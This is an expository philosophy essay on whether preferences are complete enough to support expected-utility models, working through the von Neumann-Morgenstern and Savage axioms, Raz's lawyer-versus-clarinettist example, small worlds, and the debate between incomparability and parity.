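# Are Preferences Complete Enough to Justify Expected-Utility Models of Agents?

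## What does expected utility assume about preferences?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, statistics and philosophy. It models an agent, usually a person, as assigning a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome of an action. An action's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to bring an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. For her, being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. With the umbrella, she gets 5 whatever the weather. Without it, her expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should bring it.

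The arithmetic is easy once we have the 5, the 0 and the 10. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from an agent's preferences between gambles. Their theorem needs four conditions, or axioms. One of them, completeness, says that for any two options the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Critics object that many people cannot rank a life in law against a life in music, would not call the two exactly tied, and are not irrational for this. If the critics are right, such people have no utility scale of the kind the theory describes, and it is unclear how much of the theory they can still use.

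### The four axioms

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with stated probabilities. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize, and a prize may itself be a lottery. We write X ≽ Y when the agent finds X at least as good as Y. She prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X. She is indifferent between them, written X ~ Y, when both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

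Completeness requires that for any lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. For example, an agent offered tea or coffee must prefer the tea, prefer the coffee, or value them exactly equally.

Expected utility assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, must like tea at least as much as milk.

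Continuity requires that if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y for some probability p. For the same drinker, some gamble between tea and milk is exactly as good as coffee for certain.

Independence requires that, for any Z and any probability p above 0, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z. For example, if an agent prefers tea to coffee, she must also prefer a coin flip between tea and milk to a coin flip between coffee and milk.

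Continuity and independence are also disputed. Many people think they would not risk their life for $10 at any odds, which would violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would cross the street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and so accept a tiny chance of being killed by a car for the same gain. The best-known counterexample to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. It involves two lotteries, each decided by drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets. The safe lottery pays $2,400 on every ticket. The risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the safe lottery. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is then cut to nothing in both lotteries, many of the same people switch to the risky one. Independence forbids this switch because the change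 is the same in both lotteries. These people have a definite preference in both cases, so this objection to the theory is separate from the one about completeness.

The theorem itself covers any finite set of outcomes, together with all the lotteries one can build from them. An agent's preferences over those lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that

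X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y), where EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

Here o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes of X and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. Such a function is an expected-utility representation of the agent's preferences. The "if and only if" means that an agent must have complete preferences to have such a representation. Expected utilities are real numbers, so for any two options, either one has a higher expected utility or they are equal. The agent must therefore prefer one of the options or be indifferent between them.

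### Building the scale

The proof works by constructing a utility function, and a small example shows most of how. In the decision-theory entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Cardiff, the best outcome, is assigned a utility of 1, and Amsterdam, the worst, a utility of 0. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds. She takes the gamble when Cardiff is nearly certain, and Bangkok when Cardiff is very unlikely. If she is exactly indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 0.75.

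Now take two lotteries that she has never considered. One offers an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, the other a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam. Their expected utilities are

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

so she should prefer the gamble on Cardiff, by a small margin. The axioms explain why this sum has any authority over her. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so independence lets us put that gamble in Bangkok's place. The even chance of Bangkok becomes an even chance of a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, which is a 37.5% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. Against it stands a 40% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. The same substitution turns every lottery over the three cities into some overall chance of Cardiff, and she prefers whichever chance is higher.

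The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok becomes 4, the two lotteries become 2.5 and 2.6, and the ranking stays the same. In general, the ranking is preserved if all the utilities are multiplied by a positive constant and another constant is added, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Other changes can alter the ranking of lotteries even if they keep the cities in the same order. If Bangkok had 0.9 instead of 0.75 on the original scale, the three cities would keep their ranking, but the even chance of Bangkok would have a utility of 0.45 and would beat the gamble on Cardiff, at 0.4.

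The construction relies on completeness when the traveller names her odds, because there must be one chance of Cardiff at which she is exactly indifferent between Bangkok and the gamble. Suppose instead that she prefers Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is below 0.6 and the gamble when it is above 0.85, but in between she neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Continuity, in the form above, then fails too, since it requires a point of indifference. Her preferences limit Bangkok's utility to the range from 0.6 to 0.85 but don't determine a single number within it. The even chance of Bangkok is worth 0.3 if that utility is 0.6, which is less than the gamble on Cardiff, and 0.425 if it is 0.85, which is more. Some formal theories use the whole range instead of a single number.

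### What the numbers mean

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used the word "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and this older meaning causes confusion. In the modern theory, utility measures preference. Cardiff has the higher number because the traveller prefers Cardiff, and the number does not explain why she does. Utility is also different from money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to, so the same sums must have different utilities for the two men. The preferences need not be selfish. An agent who would rather give to charity than dine well, or would die to save her child, can satisfy all four axioms.

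The theorem does not show that an agent whose preferences can be represented with a utility function has those utilities in her head and consults them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, several philosophers have objected that she need not have a utility function at all. The same preferences also fit a description on which she has incoherent degrees of belief and fails to maximise expected utility. Some further argument has to show that the expected-utility description is true, or at least more useful. The scale also does not measure how much anyone enjoys anything. Two travellers may both put Bangkok at 0.75 even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

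Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, which suits roulette better than ordinary life. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) how to derive probabilities from preferences too. In one of his examples, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten, without being told the odds. Suppose he would rather win a prize if the egg is good than win the same prize if a coin lands heads. Then, on Savage's definition, he thinks a good egg is more likely than heads. Enough preferences of this kind, if they obey Savage's axioms, determine a single probability for every event, along with a utility scale like the traveller's.

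Completeness is part of the first of those axioms, and it covers more here than it did with lotteries because the options are all the possible assignments of outcomes to states of the world, including ones that nobody could carry out. The expected-utility entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an objection by the psychologist Duncan Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes that there would have to be an act that brings total bliss for everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race. An agent with complete preferences must rank that act against all the others. This doubt about completeness doesn't depend on examples involving law or music.

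### Two careers

The standard example of a comparison that people cannot complete comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells it. Someone can become a successful lawyer (A) or a successful clarinettist (B). Let A+ be the legal career with slightly higher pay and A− the same career with slightly lower pay. She prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but has no preference between A and B. This could mean that she is indifferent between them or that she cannot compare them, and we can distinguish these by varying the salary.

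| Comparison | If she is indifferent between A and B | If she has a preferential gap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | exact tie | no preference |
| A+ and B | prefers A+ | no preference |
| A− and B | prefers B | no preference |

Indifference is a tie that any small improvement to either option breaks. If A ~ B and she prefers A+ to A, then by transitivity she must prefer A+ to B. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that some small improvements do not remove. A large enough improvement may still remove it. For example, she might well choose law at ten times the salary. Indifference means that both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold, while a gap means that neither does, so preferences with gaps are incomplete.

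Savage described a test for whether a person is indifferent between two acts. If they are, adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one act should make them prefer it. He was not quite satisfied with the test, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. But he thought it better than asking people to introspect, because he wanted preference and indifference to be observable, at least in principle, in decisions.

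A gap in preferences can look like intransitivity if one starts from a different relation. Savage used "is not preferred to" instead of "at least as good as". This makes completeness nearly trivial, because nobody can prefer each of two acts to the other, so at least one is always not preferred. But transitivity can now fail. For the graduate with a gap, A+ is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to A, so transitivity would require that A+ is not preferred to A. Yet she does prefer A+ to A, since it is the same job with more pay. An author who treats every lack of preference as a tie will therefore call her preferences intransitive, while another would call them incomplete.

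The terms so far describe her attitudes. Two more describe the careers themselves and what makes them good. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, remarks that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas", and reference works do use the word differently. The current encyclopedia entry applies it to options when neither is better and they are not equally good. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves it for abstract values and uses "incomparable" for the concrete things that bear them. The older usage is more helpful because it separates two facts that don't always occur together. Values are incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement. Options are incomparable when none is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive comparison holds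 between them.

Artistic expression and financial security may well have no common unit, but some musical careers can still be comparable with some legal ones. For example, a brilliant life as a clarinettist may be plainly better than a miserable one in a failing law office. The qualification about other positive comparisons is there because Chang argues for a fourth relation, parity, under which A and B could be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal.

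An agent can also have a preferential gap between options that aren't incomparable, and vice versa. The graduate might have a gap between two careers, one of which is in fact better for her, because she knows too little about them. She might also prefer law to music on a whim, even though the two are incomparable.

### Three claims about completeness

People who argue about completeness are sometimes arguing about different claims. One is that real agents have complete preferences. This is a psychological claim, and observation can refute it if preference means more than choice. On the "revealed preference" view popular among economists, an agent's preferences are her choices or her dispositions to choose. She has to end up doing something, so completeness holds automatically, and the graduate who drifts into law counts as having preferred it or been indifferent. Most philosophers and decision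 theorists take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, according to the decision-theory entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On that view, a person can choose without having made such a judgment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed that it might be more realistic to admit people who can neither say which of two things they prefer nor call them equally desirable. They regarded how often this happens as a question of fact.

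The claim that rational agents must have complete preferences is a separate one, and evidence about what people are like does not settle it. Savage explained the distinction by comparing his axioms to logic. Logic is crude as a prediction of what people believe, since people make mistakes, and its main value is as a standard for catching those mistakes. Savage likewise thought his axioms "crude and shallow" as a description of behaviour, and wanted them mainly to check his own decisions for consistency. Whether completeness belongs in such a standard is less clear than whether transitivity does. Savage wrote that preferring f to g, g to h and h to f made him uncomfortable in much the way that a contradiction in his beliefs did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility gives the example of an electrician who has never given much thought to whether she would rather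 be a singer or an astronaut, and she does not seem to have contradicted herself.

Many philosophers therefore hold that rationality governs the judgments a person makes but does not require her to make one about every pair of options. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists replace completeness with the weaker requirement that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating any other requirement, especially transitivity. The graduate meets this requirement because she could come to rank A+, A and A− all above B, or all below it, and remain consistent. Defenders of completeness need a reason why she should fill the gaps now. They usually appeal to a money pump, a series of trades, each allowed by her preferences, that leaves her worse off by her own standards.

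The last claim is that it is useful to model agents as if their preferences were complete. This can be true even when the other two claims are false. An economist who wants to know how many young lawyers will quit after a pay cut may predict well with a utility function fitted to the whole profession, even if many of its members have gaps in their preferences and are rationally entitled to them. But if the model records the graduate's lack of preference between A and B as a tie, it will predict that a slight rise in pay always sends her to law school, and there is no reason to expect that if she has a real gap. How much this matters depends on the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory observes that completeness is more plausible when every option is an investment portfolio than when someone must weigh teaching two more people to read against helping two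 more people live to sixty.

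## Why do games and profit fit the model so well?

Investment portfolios are easy to compare because they all end in a sum of money. Outcomes in games are even easier to compare. A game of chess can end only in a win, a draw or a loss. The players know before the first move how these outcomes are scored on a single scale, and what happens on the board matters only through the result. A pure profit problem comes close to this. A trader who cares only about profit cannot foresee every event that will move the market, but she knows that each will matter to her only for the dollars she gains or loses.

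If a game can end only in a win or a loss, the expected-utility axioms require little of a player's preferences. If a win has a utility of 1 and a loss has a utility of 0, the expected utility of a move is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, where p is the probability of winning after that move. A player who can assign this probability to each move, and who prefers a higher probability of winning to a lower one, has complete preferences over her moves.

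In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen attributes much of the pleasure of games to this clarity. The designer tells the players what to care about, and for a while they care about it. Outside games, Nguyen cares about philosophy, rock climbing and his family, and he knows of no way to calculate whether he should work today or take his children to the aquarium. Some computer games have two currencies with no exchange rate between them, such as experience points and gold, but earning more of one usually helps a player earn more of the other, so she rarely has to choose.

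The graduate who must choose between law (A) and music (B) has none of these advantages. She cannot list how either career might turn out, and she has no common scale for artistic expression and financial security. Her way of scoring the outcomes is not fixed in advance either. The philosopher David Schmidtz (2025), in *Assumptions in Decision Science*, observes that people tend to become the kind of person for whom their major choices make sense. Someone comparing friends mainly lacks the common scale, since she may know two people very well and still have no rate at which to trade loyalty against wit. A scientist considering a research project mainly lacks the list of outcomes, since a scientist who could write down every possible finding beforehand would have done much of the work already. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*,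 describes a similar difficulty in designing a house. The architect starts without a definite test of a good house, and he may think of new shapes and materials at any stage.

These absences threaten completeness to different degrees. An agent doesn't need a ready-made score, because von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive one from her preferences. An incomplete list of outcomes is more serious, because nobody has a preference about an outcome she has never thought of, though she may form one as soon as she hears of it. The lack of a common scale is the hardest to fix, because the graduate could learn everything about both careers and still neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them.

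People sometimes add a score to an activity that had none. Disney ranked its hospitality workers by speed on leaderboards, and Nguyen reports that both productivity and the injury rate rose. In a Science Friday radio interview, he used the term "value capture" for cases in which people come to care directly about a simplified measure of their values. An expected-utility model will probably predict their choices better than before, but this is not evidence that the score measures what they used to care about.

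### Exchange rates in chess

Bruce Edmonds argues in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* (1997) that even chess lacks a single scale for much of the game. In the opening, nobody can calculate which moves lead to a win, so players go by rough indicators such as how many pieces they have, how many central squares they control, how far their pawns have advanced, and how much time remains on the clock. A player may give up a pawn to gain a tempo, getting her pieces into play one move sooner. Edmonds points out that the rate at which she trades one for the other varies with the position and the opponent, and might even differ between two matches that reach the same position against the same opponent. He concludes that the trade-off is a result of her decision and not a motive for it, and that a utility function so dependent on context would predict very little.

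The probability of winning supplies an exchange rate between a pawn and a tempo. Suppose that in some position a chess player would win 55% of the time if she kept a pawn and 60% if she gave it up for a tempo. The tempo is then worth more than the pawn. In an endgame, the same pawn may decide the result, and a tempo may be worth much less. The rate changes because the pawn now contributes more to winning, while the value of winning stays the same. Simon similarly described the evaluation scores in chess programs as a means of predicting what a move will lead to in the real game.

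Edmonds is still right about the limits on what players can work out. As Simon noted, the best move is well defined in principle, but players and programs have to settle for an approximation, and they keep revising the problem as the opponent surprises them. A player may therefore be unable to rank a knight sacrifice against a quiet move, even if the sacrifice also wins her an extra pawn. This preferential gap comes from ignorance, and it would close if someone told her the winning chances of both moves. The graduate has no goal comparable to winning, so more information about the two careers may not close her gap.

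Edmonds extends his argument to firms by imagining companies that aim merely to survive and watch several indicators, including profit, customer loyalty and the predictability of their cash flow. If survival were really their only aim, they could trade these indicators off according to how each affects the probability of survival. But owners usually want to be paid as well, so they need some rate at which to trade profit against survival.

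### Profit and risk

Profit also gives less guidance than winning does because it can take more than two values. Suppose a firm can have either a sure profit of $90,000 or an even chance of $200,000 or nothing. Its owner wants as much profit as possible, so she ranks $200,000 above $90,000 and $90,000 above nothing, but this aim doesn't determine whether she should gamble. She could maximise expected profit and take the gamble, since its expected profit is 0.5 × $200,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $100,000. But she would then be adopting an attitude to risk, and she could reasonably adopt another.

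For instance, Daniel Bernoulli suggested as a rule of thumb that utility is the logarithm of a person's total wealth, so that each extra dollar matters less the more she has. If the owner has other wealth of w, the gamble is better when

½ log(w + 200) + ½ log(w) > log(w + 90).

This is the same as w(w + 200) > (w + 90)², which simplifies to w > 405. She should gamble if she has more than $405,000 and take the sure profit if she has less. She prefers more profit to less in either case.

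As Savage explains, Bernoulli also showed that a person can ignore these complications when the stakes are small compared with her wealth. A smooth utility curve is then nearly a straight line over the range in question, so maximising expected profit is almost the same as maximising expected utility. With larger stakes, the two can lead to different choices. For example, a prudent merchant insures his ship even though the premium lowers his expected wealth.

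A firm's owners will therefore agree on maximising profit if the profit is certain, reaches them all at the same time, and is all they want from the firm. Under risk, they will agree on maximising expected profit if they also share the same estimates of the odds and each has only a small part of her wealth at stake. Otherwise they may disagree. Suppose two women own a firm equally, and it must choose between a plan that pays each of them $45,000 for certain and one that gives each an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. Both have Bernoulli's utility function, but one has $100,000 in other wealth and the other has $1 million. An owner with $202,500 in other wealth would be indifferent between the plans, so the first woman prefers the sure profit and the second prefers the gamble. Owners may also disagree about things other than money, for example if one of them lives downwind of the factory.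 Even when owners disagree, each may have complete preferences.

### Small worlds

Taken literally, Savage's theory applies to a single decision in which a person chooses a plan for the rest of her life, covering every possible state of the world. Savage associated this ideal with the proverb "Look before you leap", and he wrote that taking it to its logical extreme would be "utterly ridiculous". People cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. They instead isolate a fairly simple problem and leave out nearly everything else. Savage called such a problem a small world, in contrast to the grand world that includes everything. He based any claim that his theory was realistic on the idea that some small worlds work like the grand one.

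In his example, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three sure outcomes. But how much Jones will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm, and he would not want either car if a family illness were about to leave him short of money. So an outcome in the small world is an uncertain prospect in the grand world.

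Ignoring this can produce errors even when Jones's choices look consistent. Suppose he thinks a hot summer and a cool one are equally likely. A convertible would add 3 to his utility in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one, or 2 on average. We offer him a choice of two lottery tickets. The first pays a convertible if the summer is hot, so the ticket is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him. The second gives him a 70% chance of a convertible, decided by drawing numbers from a drum, so it is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. He takes the first. An observer who treats the convertible as a fixed prize will conclude that Jones thinks a hot summer is more than 70% likely. Savage's formula for the distorted probability gives 1.5/2, or 75%, but Jones's actual probability is 50%.

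The drum avoids this problem because its numbers affect an ordinary person's life only through the prize, and Savage was confident that his theory could safely be used there. Most games are similar because the players agree to treat the result as separate from everything else. This separation can fail, as when a father would rather his daughter won. Savage could not state a general rule for choosing good small worlds and thought the choice depended on judgment and experience.

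Making a world small doesn't make preferences complete, however. In Savage's construction, an agent prefers one small-world option to another exactly when he prefers the corresponding grand-world option, so his small-world preferences are complete only because Savage has already assumed that his grand-world preferences are. *The Bounded Bayesian* (2013) addresses the question of what justifies the theory in a small world if its axioms presuppose coherence in the grand world. It assumes only that the agent would rather use a larger model if she could compute it, and finds conditions under which a series of small models converges on the larger model's probabilities. This helps with beliefs more than with values. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) departs further from Savage by treating it as normal for a choice to change when more considerations are made explicit, which can never happen on Savage's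 view.

The philosopher Brian Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, abandons the grand world. He argues that no person can have a rational standard of evaluation that covers everything she could care about, and that people form their preferences for each problem around a goal they adopt for it. A game comes with such a goal. The graduate's problem is small enough, with only two options, but she has several goals and no obvious reason to base her choice on just one of them.

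### MacIver's objection

In *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory*, David MacIver argues that the theory can be useful only in bounded domains that the agent understands very well. He accepts that utilities are sometimes helpful, but he objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's version requires an agent to know how good the best outcome is and how bad the worst is, and to know everything in between well enough to have real preferences about it. He considers money a hard case because nobody has much idea how good it would be to own the entire world economy.

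The claim about best and worst outcomes seems overstated. The end points of a utility scale are arbitrary, and an agent can measure an outcome against any two others, one ranked above it and one ranked below it. Savage's proof joins these local scales into one. A trader can therefore compare two contracts without considering the world economy. The demand for familiarity is a better objection, because an agent who doesn't know an outcome well may have no preference about it.

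MacIver also appeals to Fredkin's paradox, the observation that a choice becomes harder as the options become closer in value, even though the choice matters less. Finding the exact point of indifference would take unlimited precision or computation. A sensible agent won't bother, so near a tie it will choose partly at random, perhaps taking one option 60% of the time. If this is right, no physical agent has exactly the preferences that the theorem describes, even at a roulette table. The graduate's case is different, because random choice near a tie should fade once one option is noticeably better, but her gap remains after a rise in pay that she notices and wants.

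His remaining objection is that people learn what they like by trying things. He would probably accept a durian if offered one, and would probably refuse a second. A defender can answer that the first durian comes with information and the second doesn't, so they are different options. That answer works if he can say beforehand how much the information is worth to him, but it works less well for experiences that change what a person values.

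MacIver concedes that people come to behave roughly like utility maximisers in small domains that they can understand well and where they have strong incentives to maximise. Professional poker is a likely example. But familiar prizes are not always enough to produce this behaviour. Many people violate the independence axiom in Allais's example, even though its lotteries involve only money and numbered tickets.

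### Does utility only redescribe choice?

A defender can reply that the axioms don't mention games or money. On this view, the theory applies wherever a suitable utility function exists, and the graduate may have one that gives some weight to music, security and everything else she cares about. But such a function is very easy to find after she has chosen, because we can assign the higher number to whichever option she picked, law or music.

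The economist Geoffrey Hodgson gives an example from political science in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (2003). Some early models of voters as utility maximisers predicted that nobody would vote in a large election, since one vote almost never changes the result and voting takes time. Millions of people vote anyway. Theorists then supposed that people get utility from the act of voting, and the models fitted better. The evidence had refuted one model but not the general claim that voters maximise utility. Hodgson cites the economist Lawrence Boland, who argued that no observation could refute the claim that everyone maximises something. If a critic finds a person who seems to maximise nothing, a defender can always reply that she may be maximising something the critic has missed. Boland did not think this made the claim empty, because it could still be false.

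Edmonds makes the related point that we cannot explain a choice with a utility function we inferred from that same choice. To avoid this circularity, the function has to predict what the agent will do in other situations.

Expected utility can meet this demand, as long as we first fix the outcomes and their utilities. For instance, the traveller's answer about Bangkok committed her to preferring one new lottery to another, and she might have chosen differently. We can test the graduate in the same way. If she chooses law over music, the defender must predict that she would also choose A+ over B, whereas someone with a preferential gap might choose B. The defender could still save the theory by treating law chosen on Monday and law chosen on Friday as different outcomes, but we can't use a function with a separate number for every occasion to predict her next choice.

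Hodgson holds that the predictions in such tests come entirely from the added assumptions. This is true of the bare claim that people maximise something, but once an analyst specifies the outcomes and a utility function, people's choices can contradict her model. In a game or a pure profit problem, she can take most of that specification from the rules or the accounts before she sees anyone choose. To model a career choice, she would have to get it from the graduate, who may not have a complete ranking to report.

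## Can two options be neither better, worse nor equal?

The graduate may have no complete ranking to report simply because she hasn't finished working one out. But there may also be nothing for her to work out, if neither career is better than the other and the two are not equally good. The main reason to believe in such cases is the small-improvement argument. For law (A), music (B) and better-paid law (A+), it runs as follows:

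1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good. If they were, A+ would be better than B.
5. So A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

Savage used small bonuses in a similar way to test for indifference, but he was asking about a person's preferences, while these premises are about the careers themselves. Ronald de Sousa turned the idea into an argument in 1974, still in terms of preference. Joseph Raz restated it in 1986 as a claim about value, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to conflicting moral requirements. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, named the argument and insisted that all its comparisons be in the same respect, such as goodness as a career. Otherwise, a critic could say that higher pay makes A+ better only as a legal career, whereas we compared law with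 music in a different respect. Chang answers that we can also make the argument about two legal careers. If neither a job in public-interest law nor one in corporate law is the better legal career, an extra $1,000 for the public-interest lawyer need not make hers the better one.

Anyone who distrusts these judgments about particular jobs can consider a more abstract version. A legal career that pays badly enough is worse than the musical one, but raising its salary a dollar at a time eventually makes it better. Chang finds it plausible that a single dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one. If so, at some salary in between, law is neither better nor worse than music. The two are not equal at that salary either. If they were, fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would separate a worse career from a better one.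 But someone who believes that careers have exact values will reject the premise about the dollar, because on an exact scale some one-dollar raise must make the worse career better.

Philosophers have explained cases like the graduate's in four main ways. One career may be better without our knowing it, the careers may be incomparable, they may be on a par, or "better" may be too vague to settle the matter.

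### Ignorance

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Regan holds that if we specify any two things well enough, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. If he is right, the graduate can't conclude that neither career is better, only that she doesn't know which one is. It is natural to think this about careers, because they involve so many considerations that are easy to weigh wrongly. It also explains why a small rise in pay doesn't settle which career is better. Similarly, someone who lifts two suitcases may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after adding a pair of socks to one, although both have exact weights.

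Another argument comes from language. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend the principle that, for any comparative expression in natural language, if two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one of them is at least as F as the other. They argue that we need this principle to explain why some obviously good inferences are valid. Suppose law would be a good career for the graduate and music would not. It seems to follow that law would be better for her, and the principle lets us prove this. Music is not at least as good as law, since otherwise it would be good too, so law must be at least as good as music, and therefore better. Without the principle, the careers might be incomparable even though only one of them is good. Dorr and colleagues add that exceptions to the principle would have absurd consequences. If they are right, one of any two careers is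 at least as good as the other, but it could still be vague which one.

Chang replies with the case of someone who tastes a sharp, pungent coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the jasmine would taste better to her than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. She has some authority over how drinks taste to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee may be fading by the time she drinks the tea, as had happened to him with whiskies. Chang therefore adds an example in which a person looks at two dresses side by side and judges which she likes better.

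Someone who thinks we merely don't know how the options compare could concede these cases but maintain that view about careers, since nobody has the same authority over which career is better. In response, Chang imagines a philosophy department comparing the published work of two candidates, Aye and Bea. The committee reads everything, consults experts around the world, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang argues that its members have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for a ranking, so her opponents must explain why careful judges would be wrong so systematically. This example is less convincing than the one about taste, because the committee would have much the same evidence if Aye were more talented by an amount too small for its methods to detect.

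Ignorance has more trouble with the graduate's preferences than with her beliefs. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that law is better by 10 units and that music is better by 10, and that a rise in pay adds 1 unit to law. The expected advantage of A+ over B is then

0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−9) = 1,

so she should prefer A+ to B, even though she still has no idea which career is better. Likewise, someone who thought either suitcase equally likely to be the heavier, and who would win a prize for picking correctly, should pick the one with the added socks. Uncertainty about value is therefore not enough to produce a preferential gap in someone who maximises expected value. She would also have to lack definite probabilities.

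### Incomparability

Raz accepts the premises of the small-improvement argument and concludes that the careers are incomparable. On his test, two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and some actual or possible third option is better than one of them but not better than the other. A+ is such an option, since it is better than A but not better than B. On his view, even if the graduate knows everything about both careers, her reasons for law are neither stronger than, weaker than, nor equal to her reasons for music.

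Raz also has an argument that does not depend on small improvements. Andersson and Herlitz describe his example of time spent with one's spouse in the essay collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022). Raz thinks that we should not even consider exchanging this time for money, and that refusing to consider it is part of what it is to have the relationship. This may be true of marriage, but it doesn't show that the time and the money are incomparable. A husband might refuse to put a price on his wife's company because he considers it far more valuable than anything he could be paid.

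If no comparison holds between two careers, it is also unclear how anyone could rationally choose between them. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, observes that people who face such choices sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one option. Raz tries to account for this with the example of a person choosing between a pear and a banana, which are incomparable. He holds that she may rationally take the pear because she wants it, even though wanting it does not make it better. Chang replies that if the want is relevant to which fruit she should choose, it should have been included in the comparison from the start, and the pear would have been better. If the want is not relevant, the chooser changes the question by introducing it later.

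Raz could answer more simply that the graduate does not need stronger reasons for law than for the alternative. If she picks law for the security, she has a good reason, and nothing she turned down was better. Chang denies that this is enough when the options are incomparable, because practical reasoning then yields no conclusion about how they compare. But we often call a decision reasonable without assuming that the reasons for it were stronger than those for the alternative, so this objection does not refute Raz.

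A more serious problem is that the small-improvement argument shows at most that A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good. To conclude, as Raz does, that the two are incomparable, we must also assume that no other comparison could hold between them. Chang calls this assumption the trichotomy thesis. She asks us to imagine people who recognise only "better" and "worse", and who therefore call two equally good things incomparable. Raz may be making the same mistake by overlooking a fourth relation.

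### Parity

Chang believes the overlooked relation is parity. In her main argument for it, the chaining argument, she supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. She then introduces Talentlessi, an imaginary, very bad sculptor.

1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, since he is clearly more creative.
2. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only slightly and in a single respect.
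3. Such a small difference cannot make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart if the sculptor before him was comparable.
4. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.
5. Since he is not better than Michelangelo, worse or equal, some fourth relation must hold between them.

Chang concedes that small differences sometimes affect comparability. Suppose we cannot compare one person's well-being with another's, and we call an outcome better only if somebody gains and nobody loses. An outcome in which Ann has 10 units and Bob has 9 is then incomparable with one in which Ann has 9 and Bob has 10. But if we give Ann one more unit in the second outcome, both people have 10, and it becomes better than the first. Chang therefore limits the argument to cases in which we compare options by balancing their merits against one another. She thinks careers are often like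 this, since we weigh a high salary against pleasant surroundings. A follower of Raz may reply that the dispute is about whether we can always balance artistic expression against security.

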